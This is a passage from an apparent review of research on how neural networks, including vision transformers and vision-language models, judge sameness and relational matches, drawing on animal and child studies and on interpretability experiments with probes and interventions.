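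Later experiments also suggest that results depend on training conditions. Vaishnav and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers on between 500 and 120,000 images per problem. ResNet-50 needed only 500 images to do well on some spatial problems but 120,000 for problem 21, which involves rotated and resized copies. Adding an attention module reduced the number of images needed for the harder problems. Gupta and colleagues got good results from Kim and colleagues' six-layer architecture by changing only the training.

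The reply is convincing evidence against the claim that networks without feedback cannot learn these problems, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they memorise arrangements. Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on the SVRT but not on PSVRT, so their results don't show whether it would also struggle as the images grew. A larger network might succeed only because it has room for more templates. Puebla and Bowers found that a ResNet-50 with nearly perfect accuracy on problem 1 did badly on many altered versions.

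### Colour, texture and shape

Tartaglini and colleagues varied which properties of the objects matched, whereas PSVRT varies how the objects are arranged. Their coloured shapes combine 16 outlines with various colours and textures. A greyscale version removes the colour but keeps the texture, and a masked version replaces each object with a uniform grey silhouette. They trained networks on one version and tested them on all three.

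A vision transformer trained from scratch on the coloured version scored 92.9% on new coloured objects but only 66.2% on greyscale objects and 62.6% on silhouettes, so it evidently depended heavily on colour. It may also have used another property, such as size, because the silhouettes are all the same grey and a rule that compared only colour would have scored 50% on them.

The CLIP-pretrained transformer seemed to have no such bias. After training on coloured objects, it scored above 98% on both other versions. But removing colour shows only whether a network can do the task without it, because a network that compares colours when they are available and shapes when they aren't would score just as well.

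To test what the networks do when only some properties match, Tartaglini and colleagues made eight sets of pairs, one for each combination of matching and non-matching colour, texture and shape. The table gives the percentage of pairs labelled "same" (median of five training runs). The headings give the network and the version of the coloured shapes used in training.

| What matches | ViT from scratch, coloured | CLIP ViT, coloured | CLIP ViT, masked | CLIP ResNet-50, masked |
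|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Shape | 15% | 1% | 4% | 90% |
| Texture | 17% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 24% | 95% |
| Colour | **86%** | 12% | 0% | 5% |
| Colour and shape | 87% | 41% | 47% | 92% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | **89%** | **2%** | 7% |
| All three | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tartaglini and colleagues define sameness as an exact match, so the right answer is "same" only in the last row. The transformer trained from scratch came close to judging by colour alone. It answered "same" for 86% of the pairs that matched only in colour. Whatever else matched, matching the colours raised the share of "same" answers by 71 to 81 percentage points, while matching the shapes changed it by at most one point.

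The CLIP transformer trained on coloured objects labelled 89% of the pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape as "same", so it was not comparing shapes reliably. But it gave that label to only 12% of the pairs that matched in colour alone. It seems to have required high overall similarity, to which colour and texture contributed more than shape.

Training on silhouettes reduced the 89% to 2%. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the CLIP transformer is biased towards colour and texture, and learns to compare shapes only when there is nothing else to compare in its training images. The figures support the first part of this, but the network trained on silhouettes doesn't follow a pure shape rule. It labelled as "same" only 4% of the pairs that shared just their shape, whereas a shape rule would accept all of them. The network needed matching shapes to answer "same", but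 they weren't enough on their own. One possible reason is that all the silhouettes were the same grey, so the network never had to treat objects of different colours as the same.

The CLIP ResNet-50 trained on silhouettes came much closer to judging sameness by shape alone. It accepted at least 90% of pairs with matching shapes and at most 7% of the others. It ignored differences in colour and texture, unlike the other network, which had the same kind of pretraining and training images.

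This doesn't show that ResNet-50 had the more general representation of shape. Without colour and texture, there are only 16 distinct silhouettes, so the networks had probably seen the test silhouettes in training and could have learned to recognise each one. The CLIP transformer must have learned more than that, because it scored 93.3% on handwritten characters. ResNet-50 scored 68.1% on them, so its rule may work well only for a small set of outlines.

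### Matching in an unintended respect

The transformer trained from scratch may be checking whether f(x) = f(y) for two objects x and y, as a representation of sameness should, but with f giving an object's colour instead of its whole appearance. The 86% figure therefore does not prove that the network has no representation of sameness.

In training, "same" pairs matched in every property and "different" pairs matched in none, so the labels didn't indicate which property to compare. A person who saw only those examples wouldn't know either. Errors on conflict pairs therefore show that the network's answers depend on a property other than the one the experimenters intended, not that the network is unable to compare.

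But the figures don't show that the network compares colours in general. It might respond to how many colours the whole image contains, much as pigeons may respond to how varied a display is. When each object is a single colour, counting the colours in the image and comparing the objects' colours always give the same answer. Two identical objects that are each half red and half blue would distinguish these rules, because the objects match but the image contains two colours. To show that it compares colours in general, the network would also have to succeed with colours that never appeared in training. Kellman and colleagues' twin network did badly on such a test.

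If a network passed both tests, it would be reasonable to say it represents sameness of colour. But its rule would still be a shortcut in a test of shape, as the bitmap subtractor is.

The objection applies less well to the CLIP transformer trained on coloured objects. It accepted 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture, 41% that matched in colour and shape, and 12% that matched only in colour. Comparing a single property wouldn't produce those figures, nor would requiring two particular properties to match. A threshold on overall similarity fits better, and two objects can pass such a threshold without being the same in any respect.

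One way to teach a network the intended kind of sameness is to break the correlation between visual cues and labels in training, for example by including pairs that match in colour but are labelled "different". *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that networks come to rely on colour and texture when these predict the label too well early in training. If so, adding such pairs late in training might work less well than including them from the start. The paper also argues against treating the problem as a defect of CNNs alone.

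### Near-copies and transformed copies

None of these experiments combines new objects, small relevant changes and large irrelevant ones. A test of sameness of shape, ignoring size and rotation, could do so by making four pairs from each of many held-out random curves:

| Second curve | Right answer | Rules that would give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same | Always answering "different" |
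| Copy turned, resized and recoloured | Same | Comparing pixels or colours |
| Copy with one small bend, in the same colour | Different | Comparing colours, a few corners or overall similarity |
| Unrelated curve in the same colour | Different | Comparing colours |

Ordinary accuracy would hide some failures, since a network that mislabeled only the bent copies would still score 75%. A more informative score would count a curve as passed only if the network labels all four of its pairs correctly. A network that always fails on bent copies would then score zero, as would one that always answers "same", and random guessing would pass one curve in sixteen on average.

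The bends should vary in position, to expose networks that compare only part of each curve. They should also vary in size, because a network with a loose threshold will keep answering "same" until the bend is fairly large, while one that compares shapes exactly should change its answer as soon as it can detect the bend. Researchers would need to test separately which bends the network can detect, for example by training a copy of it to tell a single curve from its bent version. People should see the same images, since a bend that they miss too is poor evidence of a difference between human and machine vision.

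In their experiments on open and closed outlines, Funke and colleagues chose the best threshold for each new set of images, so that a poorly placed one would not look like an inability to tell the images apart. This is sensible for testing whether a network has the relevant information. But with near-copies, the threshold is part of what the test should measure, because it determines which objects the network treats as the same. It would be best to report results with both the original threshold and an adjusted one.

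The alterations can also introduce a shortcut. If the bends are sharper than any in an ordinary random curve, a network could answer "different" whenever it detects a sharp bend, without comparing the curves. Funke and colleagues paired nearly identical open and closed outlines, and BagNet-33 still did well by detecting loose ends. To prevent the sharp-bend shortcut, some of the "same" pairs should contain two curves with the same sharp bend.

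## Tasks that require matching one relation to another

In the tests described so far, the network's final output is its classification of a pair of objects as same or different. High accuracy therefore can't show that this classification is explicit, meaning that the network could use it in further processing. Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) adds a step in which the network has to compare its classification of one pair with its classification of another.

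### How the task works

The subject sees a sample pair and two choice pairs. If the sample is two identical triangles (AA), the choices might be two identical circles (BB) and a square next to a star (CD). The right choice is BB, because its objects match each other, as the sample's do. If the sample is EF, a pair of different objects, then GH is right and JJ is wrong. The sample and the choices have no objects in common, so searching the choices for the sample's objects doesn't help.

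As before, f(x) is the value of object x in the respect that matters, such as its shape. Let s(x, y) be 1 if f(x) = f(y), and 0 otherwise. For a sample (a, b), the right choice is the pair (c, d) for which

s(c, d) = s(a, b)

The task involves judging equality twice, first between the objects in each pair and then between the results of those comparisons. The experimenter needs both "same" and "different" sample pairs, because if every sample were a "same" pair, a subject could ignore it and always choose the "same" pair.

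In a conflict version of the task, one choice shares an object with the sample and the other shares its relation. If the sample is AA and the choices are AC and BB, someone who matches objects picks AC because it contains an A, while someone who matches relations picks BB. Neither choice is a mistake unless the experimenter has indicated which kind of match counts.

### Why the task might require a symbol for "same"

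The psychologist David Premack (1983), in *The codes of man and beasts*, argued that judging relations between relations requires a more abstract code than mental images. *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* explains why images aren't enough. An animal can find out whether two objects are alike by mentally laying one over the other. But laying a pair of triangles (AA) over a pair of circles (BB) shows only that triangles aren't circles, not that both pairs contain matching shapes. To see that the pairs share a relation, the animal needs another method, such as labelling each pair "same" or "different" and then matching the labels.

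The bitmap subtractor has the same problem. Subtracting a picture of AA from a picture of BB leaves a large difference. The program could solve the task only by subtracting within each pair, storing whether the result was zero, and comparing the stored results. Likewise, a subject that passes must have some internal state that AA and BB produce but CD does not, and must be able to use that state to choose.

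Some animals seem to represent sameness without being able to use it to make choices. *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* describes four 18-month-old chimpanzees that played with two identical toys (AA) and then played longer with two different toys (CD) than with a new identical pair (BB). After playing with two different toys, they played longer with an identical pair. Something that AA and BB have in common must have affected their interest, yet untrained chimpanzees did not match relations. Chimpanzees that had learned plastic "words" for "same" and "different" matched relations on their first problem. Trial-and-error training without the words also worked, though it often took hundreds of trials.

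Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008, *Darwin's mistake*) argue that even success at relational match-to-sample (RMTS) can't show that a subject understands sameness as a relation. The subject could reduce each display to one number, how much its items vary, and follow the rule "if the sample varies little, choose the display that varies little". Once it has the number, it no longer needs to know what the items were or how they were related. The rule also works when each display has only two items, as an entropy cutoff does in the ordinary same-different task.

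This is a good objection to reading too much into a success, but part of Premack's argument still holds. A subject that extracts a number from one display and compares it with the number for another is using an explicit summary of each display. We don't know what that summary measures. With two items, "no variation" and "same" apply to identical sets of displays, so RMTS with pairs alone can't separate them. Displays with more items can separate them, which is why Flemming and colleagues tested baboons with mixed sets such as AAAB.

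Penn and colleagues also deny that RMTS is a simple form of analogy, as Premack had suggested. In "John loves Mary", John and Mary have different roles, whereas two identical objects have the same role. They cite Sarah, a language-trained chimpanzee who had apparently completed geometric analogies. Later tests showed that she was tracking how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

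In their commentary on Penn and colleagues' paper, Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that the ability to process relations between relations is a defining feature of human thought. Unlike Penn and colleagues, they give language and other symbol systems a central role in it.

### Results from people and animals

Adults can match relations without training, at least with large displays. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, showed about 100 adults displays of 16 icons that were either all the same or all different. On the first trial, before any feedback, 99% chose correctly. Three-year-olds did better than chance with 16 icons but guessed when each display was a pair. With pairs, 29% of five-year-olds solved the task perfectly and the rest were at chance. Children succeeded reliably at about age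 six.

The children who succeeded usually explained their choices with words such as "same" and "different", which supports the idea that a symbol helps. But nearly all four-year-olds understand these words, and most still failed with pairs. Hochmann and colleagues suggest that the relation also has to become a more obvious basis for matching, perhaps as children get better at setting aside their interest in individual objects.

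Many animals also find pairs harder than large displays. Penn and colleagues describe an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned RMTS with 16 icons per display. When the samples shrank to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons did as well as before on "same" samples but fell to chance on "different" ones, as one would expect if they were judging how varied the icons were.

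Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, trained five capuchins, and only one, Roberta, learned the task. She needed 21,888 trials with four-icon displays to reach about 70%, and then scored 67.7% on pairs. This shows that a monkey can succeed with displays as small as pairs, but it doesn't rule out that she used the variety of the icons as her cue. Hochmann and colleagues point out that very long training may teach an animal to detect the small difference in entropy between the two kinds of pair. In one study that Penn and colleagues cite, three orangutans and a gorilla succeeded with pairs even though nobody had taught them symbols.

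### Preference or inability

A subject that matches AA to AC rather than BB may be unable to match relations, or may just consider the objects more important. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* (Carstensen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two possibilities using a toy that seems to play music when the experimenter puts certain pairs of blocks on it. In one condition of the standard version, two pairs of different blocks start the music and two pairs of identical blocks don't. The participant then chooses between two new pairs, one identical and one different.

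In the ambiguous version, both pairs that start the music also contain a blue square. The participant chooses between two blue squares, which repeat the object, and a yellow circle with a red triangle, which repeat the relation. Korean three-year-olds chose the relation 53% of the time and Korean adults 52%. Adults typically succeed on the standard version, so an inability to represent the relation can't explain their 52%. In earlier experiments, three-year-olds preferred the object in the United States and the relation in China. Carstensen and colleagues attribute this difference to what children have learned to expect.

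A rate near 50% is ambiguous. Carstensen and colleagues acknowledge that the three-year-olds may have misunderstood the task and answered at random. Each participant chose only once, so the adults' rate could also mean that half of them firmly preferred the object and half the relation.

The toy task is also easier than full RMTS in that a child only has to learn that different pairs make music, and never has to decide whether a sample is "same" or "different" before choosing. Its results are good evidence of which kind of match people prefer, but weaker evidence that they can compare one relation with another.

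### Vision-language models on a conflict version

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on a conflict version of the task. Each trial has four images. The model is told that the first two are both, for example, a "QQQ", and must pick which of the other two is also a QQQ.

Each sample image shows a row of three objects of the same shape. Their colours follow one of five patterns (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB or ABC), and so do their sizes. Suppose one sample has blue circles and the other has red triangles, both in the order small, large, small (ABA). The relational match could be a row of green squares in the same size pattern. The object match would contain a blue circle and red triangles taken from the samples, but in a different pattern.

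With three colours and three sizes, a row of three objects can have 27 colour sequences and 27 size sequences. Every combination occurs once, which makes 729 trials. The models saw each trial in both answer orders, so a model that always answered "Image A" would choose the relational match exactly half of the time. Minegishi and colleagues define neither answer as correct and report only how often each model chose the relational match:

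| Model | Answering directly | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.1% | 48.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 98.8% |

The four InternVL3 models belong to one open-source family, and the number in each name gives the model's size in billions of weights. The smallest was at chance, the 8B model usually chose the object match, and the largest always chose the relational match. The smallest model probably had no consistent basis for choosing, while the 8B model probably recognised the objects and matched them. Counting only relational matches as correct would make the 8B model look worse than a model an eighth of its size.

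For the right-hand column, the prompt asked the models to think step by step before answering. It didn't mention relations, but it raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 43% to nearly 100%. Haiku could get the information it needed from these images, so its direct answers don't show that it can't match relations. But the reasoning may have done more than change a preference. A model that writes "small, large, small" for each image can compare the words, so the result doesn't show that it compared the relations before writing.

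Haiku's direct answers also depended on which property varied. It chose the relational match on 99% of trials where only size varied, but on 63% where only colour varied. Given these figures and its overall rate, it must have chosen the relational match on only about a third of the remaining trials, nearly all of which varied both properties. A general preference for objects would not explain such a large gap between size and colour.

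Each sample and each relational match had one shape, while the object match mixed shapes, so a model could have picked the image with only one shape and ignored colour and size. Minegishi and colleagues tested for this shortcut by giving the object match a single shape as well. The rates of six models changed by less than two percentage points, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain their direct answers.

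However, all six had already chosen the relational match at least 89% of the time, and the control did not include written reasoning. The gains of GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku could still be partly due to the shortcut. In the one written answer the paper prints, Claude Opus 4.6 describes the samples' common feature as three identical shapes in a row. That description would exclude any image with mixed shapes.

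### Patterns richer than sameness

Only 9 of the 729 trials use sameness alone, with three objects that match in both colour and size. The others use more complicated relations, such as ABA, in which the first and third objects match and the middle one differs. Each of the five patterns specifies which positions match, so a model could identify it by making three same-different judgements. It would also have to track which positions each judgement applied to, and do this separately for colour and size.

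A model that fails here may thus still represent sameness between two objects. Success here is harder to explain by variety than success with pairs, because AAB, ABA and ABB all contain two objects of one kind and one of another, and so have the same entropy. A model that matched by variety alone could not tell these patterns apart, although it could still solve any trial in which the object match was more or less varied than the samples.

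Minegishi and colleagues also varied the number of objects per image from 2 to 20. GPT-5.4 chose the relational match every time. GPT-5.4-mini did so about 48% of the time with two objects, 23% with three and 67% with twenty. InternVL3-14B rose from 10% with two to 83% with twenty. The researchers suggest that more objects make the relation more noticeable. Baboons and three-year-olds also do better with larger displays, apparently because they respond to variety. The weaker models could be responding to variety too, since the experiment didn't hold it constant as the number of objects grew.

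Another test required matching by number. The two samples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, which share only their count, and the choices three green circles and five red squares. Averaged over counts from two to five, GPT-5.4 chose the matching count 82.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99%. The open-source model Gemma-4-26B scored 57%, compared with 99.7% on the colour and size patterns.

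These results show that a perfect score on one kind of match does not guarantee a perfect score on another. They are weaker evidence about relations between relations, because "three" is a property of each image as a whole and the model only has to find the image with the same value. The errors could also come from miscounting or from a preference for the familiar red squares. The models date from 2025 and early 2026. Since the strongest already reached 100% on the original patterns, only harder tests like this one could show whether newer models do better.

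### What the effect of noise shows

In the original images, all "small" objects were exactly the same size and all "red" ones the same colour. Minegishi and colleagues then added random noise to each object's colour and size. Under the strongest noise, the share of relational choices fell from about 100% to 92% for Gemma-4-26B, from about 75% to 50% for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and from about 25% to 10% for InternVL3-8B, which already chose the object match more often.

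One explanation is that the models compare something close to raw pixel values. If noise makes two small objects 28 and 33 pixels wide, they are no longer exactly the same size, and an ABA pattern becomes ABC. Another explanation is that the models compare correctly but use categories such as "small" and "red", which noise makes less certain. Small uncertainties would be enough to lower accuracy, because the four images contain 24 values (a colour and a size for each of 12 objects). If a model identifies each value correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 24 right on only 79% of trials (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79), although not every error would change its answer.

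The strongest colour noise can't separate these explanations, because at the two highest levels it becomes hard to see which colour category an object belongs to, as the paper's own examples show. Size noise is more informative, because the three sizes are at least 25 pixels apart and the noise had a standard deviation of at most 8. In a follow-up with Gemma-4-E4B, the researchers kept every object within its original size category, and relational choices still fell from 78% to 69%. This counts against a model that sorts sizes perfectly and then compares only the categories. It fits a model that compares pixels, but also one that classifies unusually large "small" objects slightly less reliably. With 120 trials per condition, part of the drop may also be chance.

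The decline of InternVL3-8B to 10% is evidence against a simple version of the pixel account, in which the model matches objects pixel by pixel. Noise changes each object separately, so the objects in the object match are no longer exact copies of those in the samples. If the model worked this way, it should have chosen the object match less often, but it did so more often. The small differences seem to make the model worse at recognizing the pattern without stopping it from matching objects.

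Researchers could separate a faulty comparison from uncertain categories by asking the model to name the colour and size of every object in the noisy images, then working out which image a perfect comparison of those answers would select. If the model chose the relational match less often than that, the problem would lie in the comparison or in a preference for matching objects. Explicitly asking the model to match the pattern could help distinguish the two. The researchers would also have to say whether "same size" means the same number of pixels or the same category. If it means the same number of pixels, the noise has destroyed the relation, and a model that stops matching it is not making a mistake.

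## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron while a network judges a pair of objects, and they can also change that activity. This allows them to ask three questions, each of which demands stronger evidence than the one before:

1. Can a probe tell "same" pairs from "different" ones? A probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity.
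2. Does changing the activity that the probe reads change the network's answer in the predicted way? Such a change is called an intervention.
3. Does one signal do this for all objects, or does the network use one signal for circles, another for stars and so on?

A "yes" to the first question means little if the probe is powerful enough to compare the objects itself, even from raw pixels. Researchers therefore usually choose linear probes, which only compare a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold.

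In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues studied vision transformers trained to compare small shapes. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to make 256 objects, and two objects counted as the same only if they matched in both shape and colour. Each object filled exactly four patches of the image. Random noise in the colours ensured that even matching objects never had identical pixels. The researchers fine-tuned some networks on the same-different task and others on a version of relational match-to-sample (RMTS), in which one image contains two pairs and the network classifies whether both pairs have the same relation. On new images of these objects, CLIP-pretrained transformers scored 99.3% on the same-different task and 98.3% on RMTS.

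### Attention within objects, then between them

Each of the transformer's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads. For every patch, a head computes what share of its information to take from each patch in the image. Lepori and colleagues scored each head by the share that an object's patches took from outside the object, averaged over 1,000 images. A head with a score near 0 combines information within objects, and one with a score near 1 brings in information from elsewhere.

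In the CLIP transformer, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, attention within objects was strongest in layer 3. Attention between the two objects peaked in layer 6 on the same-different task. On RMTS, attention between the objects in each pair peaked in layer 5 and attention between the two pairs peaked later, as one would expect if the network compared the objects in each pair and then compared the results. In the last layers, the objects' patches took most of their information from background patches, which suggests that the network was using blank parts of the image to store information.

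This pattern shows where information could flow, but not what the network did with it. A transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures scored 98.0% on the same-different task without two clear stages. A DINOv2 transformer, pretrained on 142 million images without labels, showed two stages on photorealistic objects, but its accuracy on those objects was 48.0%, compared with 93.9% for the CLIP transformer. So networks can do well on simple shapes without the two stages, and having both stages doesn't guarantee success on new kinds of object.

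### Giving one object the colour of another

Lepori and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out what the early layers pass on. An interchange intervention copies part of the activity produced by one image into the network while it processes another. Suppose the main image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the right answer is "different". A second image shows a brown star and a green square, so its right answer is also "different". The researchers replace the part of the activity that supposedly encodes the orange cross's colour with the part that supposedly encodes the brown star's colour.

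If that part encodes only colour, the network should now treat the main image as two brown crosses and answer "same". If it also encodes the star's shape, the network would be comparing a star with a cross and should still answer "different". Both original images are "different", so an answer of "same" can't come from copying an answer the network had already computed.

Finding the right part is difficult. A transformer keeps a list of 768 numbers for each patch, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to this list. No single number has to stand for colour, so distributed alignment search (DAS) treats the list as a point in a 768-dimensional space. It rotates the axes of that space and selects some of the new ones, adjusting the rotation and the selection until copying the values on the selected axes has the predicted effect as often as possible. The researchers then test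 the subspace defined by these axes on images they didn't use in the search.

DAS found separate subspaces for colour and shape in the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 transformers, on both tasks. From layer 5 onwards, exchanging an object's colour or shape worked no better than chance. As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the second image, and this also worked no better than chance. The information therefore seems to be stored with the object it describes. These experiments locate f(x) and f(y), the values to be compared, but not the step that checks whether they are equal.

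Networks that separated colour and shape more cleanly also generalised better. Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned transformers from six different starting points on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. Those in which the exchanges worked more reliably tended to score higher on the other combinations and on new shapes and colours. But there were only six networks, and the two that separated colour and shape best, CLIP and DINOv2, also had by far the most pretraining data, which could explain both the cleaner separation and the better generalisation.

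### Comparing codes that no object produced

Once researchers know where a network stores colour, they can insert a code, meaning a set of values in that subspace, that no image has ever produced. Lepori and colleagues started with two objects that differed only in colour and gave both the same new colour code, which should change the answer to "same". In other trials, they started with identical objects and gave them two different new codes, which should change the answer to "different". They did the same for shape, and made the codes in four ways:

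| How the researchers made the new code | Did the CLIP transformer's answers change as predicted? |
|---|---|
| Added the codes of two known objects | Usually, in the early layers |
| Averaged the codes of two known objects | Sometimes |
| Drew each number separately from its usual distribution | Rarely |
| Drew random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | No |

This is the most important limit on what the study shows. A program that subtracted one code from the other and checked whether the result was zero would pass all four tests. The transformer evidently compares codes differently. Its comparison works for known codes and for some combinations of them. These include the sum of two colour codes, which belongs to no object in the training images, so the transformer isn't relying on a list of memorised objects.

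The failure with random numbers would be weak evidence by itself, because such codes may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to comparison. The third row is stronger evidence because every number in those codes has a plausible value and only the combination is unusual. One confound is that the researchers put the same code in all four of an object's patches for the third and fourth rows, whereas sums and averages kept the natural differences between patches. But they got broadly similar results with a CLIP transformer whose patches were large enough to hold a whole object, so losing those differences is probably not the main reason for the failures.

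The length of the codes may explain the difference between the first two rows. The average of two codes is exactly half their sum, so it points in the same direction but is half as long. If the known codes vary independently, two sums are on average about 1.4 times as far apart as two ordinary codes, and two averages only about 0.7 times as far. A network that answers "same" whenever two codes are close enough would then mistake different averages for identical ones more often than different sums. This would fit the loose threshold that Tartaglini and colleagues proposed to explain errors on rectangles. If this explanation is right, the failures with averages should mostly occur when the right answer is "different", which researchers could check.

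The limit's practical importance depends on where the codes of new objects fall. The CLIP transformer with larger patches scored 95.8% on the same-different task with entirely new shapes and colours, and 90.5% on RMTS. Most of these objects must therefore have produced codes that the network could compare. The comparison works for a wide range of objects, but the evidence doesn't show that it would work for any two.

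### A direction for "same" and a direction for "different"

In RMTS, the network has to classify each pair as "same" or "different" before it can give its final answer, so researchers can look for that intermediate result. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell "same" pairs from "different" ones using the activity in the pair's patches. For each of the two classes, the probe assigns a weight to every number in the residual stream, and each set of weights defines a direction in that space.

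In the CLIP transformer, the probe's accuracy reached its ceiling at about layer 5 and stayed high in all later layers. The researchers then added the "different" direction to the network's activity for identical pairs, and the "same" direction to its activity for different pairs. This reliably flipped the network's final answer at layer 5 but mostly failed in deeper layers. Adding the direction that matched the pair's actual relation had little effect at any layer, so the flips at layer 5 were not just due to disturbing the network.

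The main objection to probes is that they can read information the network doesn't use, and the deeper layers are an example. The probe results alone might have suggested that layer 9 was as good a place as layer 5 to look for the relation. By layer 9, the network had presumably already used that information or copied it elsewhere, so what remained in the objects' patches was still readable but no longer affected the answer.

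The intervention also worked very well on the DINOv2 transformer, but much less well on three others, which had scored between 87.7% and 93.4% on RMTS. To score that high, these three must have some internal state that depends on whether a pair matches. But that state may take a different form for different objects, or a form that adding a single vector can't change. So a good RMTS score isn't enough to show that a network has one shared signal for "same".

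### Training the two stages into a network

If separate codes and staged attention help a network compare objects, encouraging them during training should help a network that would otherwise fail. Lepori and colleagues tested this on transformers trained from scratch on 32 of the shape and colour combinations. They added two terms to the loss function. One, the disentanglement loss, rewards the network for keeping shape and colour information in separate halves of the residual stream. The other, the pipeline loss, rewards attention within objects in some layers, between the objects of a pair in later layers and, for RMTS, between pairs in layers after those.

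| Task | Added loss | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Same-different | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Same-different | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| RMTS | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
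| RMTS | Both | 95.1% | **94.1%** | 77.4% |

Either loss alone was enough on the same-different task, but on RMTS, test accuracy rose only when both were used, from 50.1% to 94.1%. (An appendix gives 91.4% for the same combination, possibly because of swapped digits.) With the pipeline loss alone, the RMTS network reached 66.1% on its training images but stayed at chance on new ones, which suggests that it memorised some of the training images.

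The appendix also breaks the pipeline loss into its parts. The disentanglement loss and the part that rewards attention between the objects of a pair were together enough for 85.6% accuracy on RMTS. When either was missing, accuracy never exceeded 61.3%, whatever else the researchers included. This makes sense if the network needs both something to compare and a way to bring it together.

The disentanglement loss uses labels for each object's shape and colour, so besides disentangling the network's codes, it provides information about which properties matter. Some of the improvement may come from this information, which ordinary training on "same" and "different" labels does not provide. The results show that this architecture can learn RMTS from these images when trained with the added loss, but they don't show that the pretrained networks succeeded for the same reason. Accuracy on unseen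 combinations was also only 77.4%, well below what a rule that works for any pair would achieve.

### Two routes to the same answer

Minegishi and colleagues examined the internal activity of vision-language models as the models chose between an image that shared the pattern of two samples (the relational match) and one that reused the samples' objects (the object match). At each layer, they measured how similar the model's activity was for each of the six pairs of these four images. They then correlated the six values with two ideal sets of values. In the first, the relational match resembles both samples and no other pair is similar. In the second, the object match resembles both samples instead.

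In two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models, the early layers grouped the images by their objects and the later layers grouped them by their relation. Grouping by relation became stronger than grouping by object about 45% of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model and 30% of the way through the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger of the two also chose the relational match more often. In the smallest model, which performed at chance, grouping by relation never became stronger.

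Minegishi and colleagues describe this as a competition between an object circuit and a relational circuit. The similarity scores are weak evidence for competition, because the two ideal patterns correlate at −0.5, so when one score rises, the other tends to fall. Later layers could also have grouped the images partly by whether their shapes were uniform, since the researchers controlled for that shortcut in the models' answers but not in these similarity scores.

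Vision networks with no relational task to solve also commonly shift from representing appearance to representing something more abstract. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared how four networks group ordinary photographs. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a simple property with it, such as warm colours or a smooth texture, compared with about 15% expected by chance. Networks trained to classify images largely lost this grouping in their late layers, but DINOv2 kept it while also grouping images by meaning. So a layer that encodes a relation may still encode appearance, and a later layer could use either.

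Interventions provide stronger evidence. Minegishi and colleagues ran Gemma-4-26B on the same trial twice, with the relational match as Image A and then as Image B. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first, at the point where the model chooses a letter. Copying most heads made almost no difference. The most influential head was in the last tenth of the network, and copying its output cut the odds of the relational answer to roughly a third. In five other models, the most influential head was also in the second half of the network.

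They then removed heads from Gemma-4-26B by setting their output to zero. The table gives the share of relational choices in 60 judgements per condition:

| Heads removed | Answering directly | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

The fall to 50% shows that the model needs these heads for direct answers, but it doesn't show what the heads do. The two runs used to find them differed only in which letter was right, so the heads may carry the result of an earlier comparison rather than the relation itself. A model that could no longer connect the images to a letter, and always chose "A", would also score 50%. If the model had switched to matching objects, it would have scored well below 50%.

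Removing the three heads also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from coloured grids and produces a new grid. Accuracy fell more than when three random heads were removed, which suggests that the three heads have a broader role. But the random heads could come from any layer, and two of the three relational heads were close to the output, where removing heads might reduce accuracy more on any task.

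The recovery with written reasoning shows that the model still had the information it needed for the relational match. Removing the three heads left colours, sizes and positions intact, so the model could describe the objects in words and compare the descriptions. This makes it doubtful that the relation resides in any one place. What the heads contribute depends on how the model reaches its answer, so testing only direct answers could wrongly suggest that removing them destroyed the model's ability to match relations, while testing only written reasoning could wrongly suggest that they were irrelevant. The CLIP transformer raises a similar problem even with a single way of answering. Its verdict on a pair affects the answer at layer 5; it can still be read out later, but it no longer affects the answer. A claim about where a network represents sameness therefore has to specify the task,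 the way of answering and the stage of processing.

### When the method creates the structure it finds

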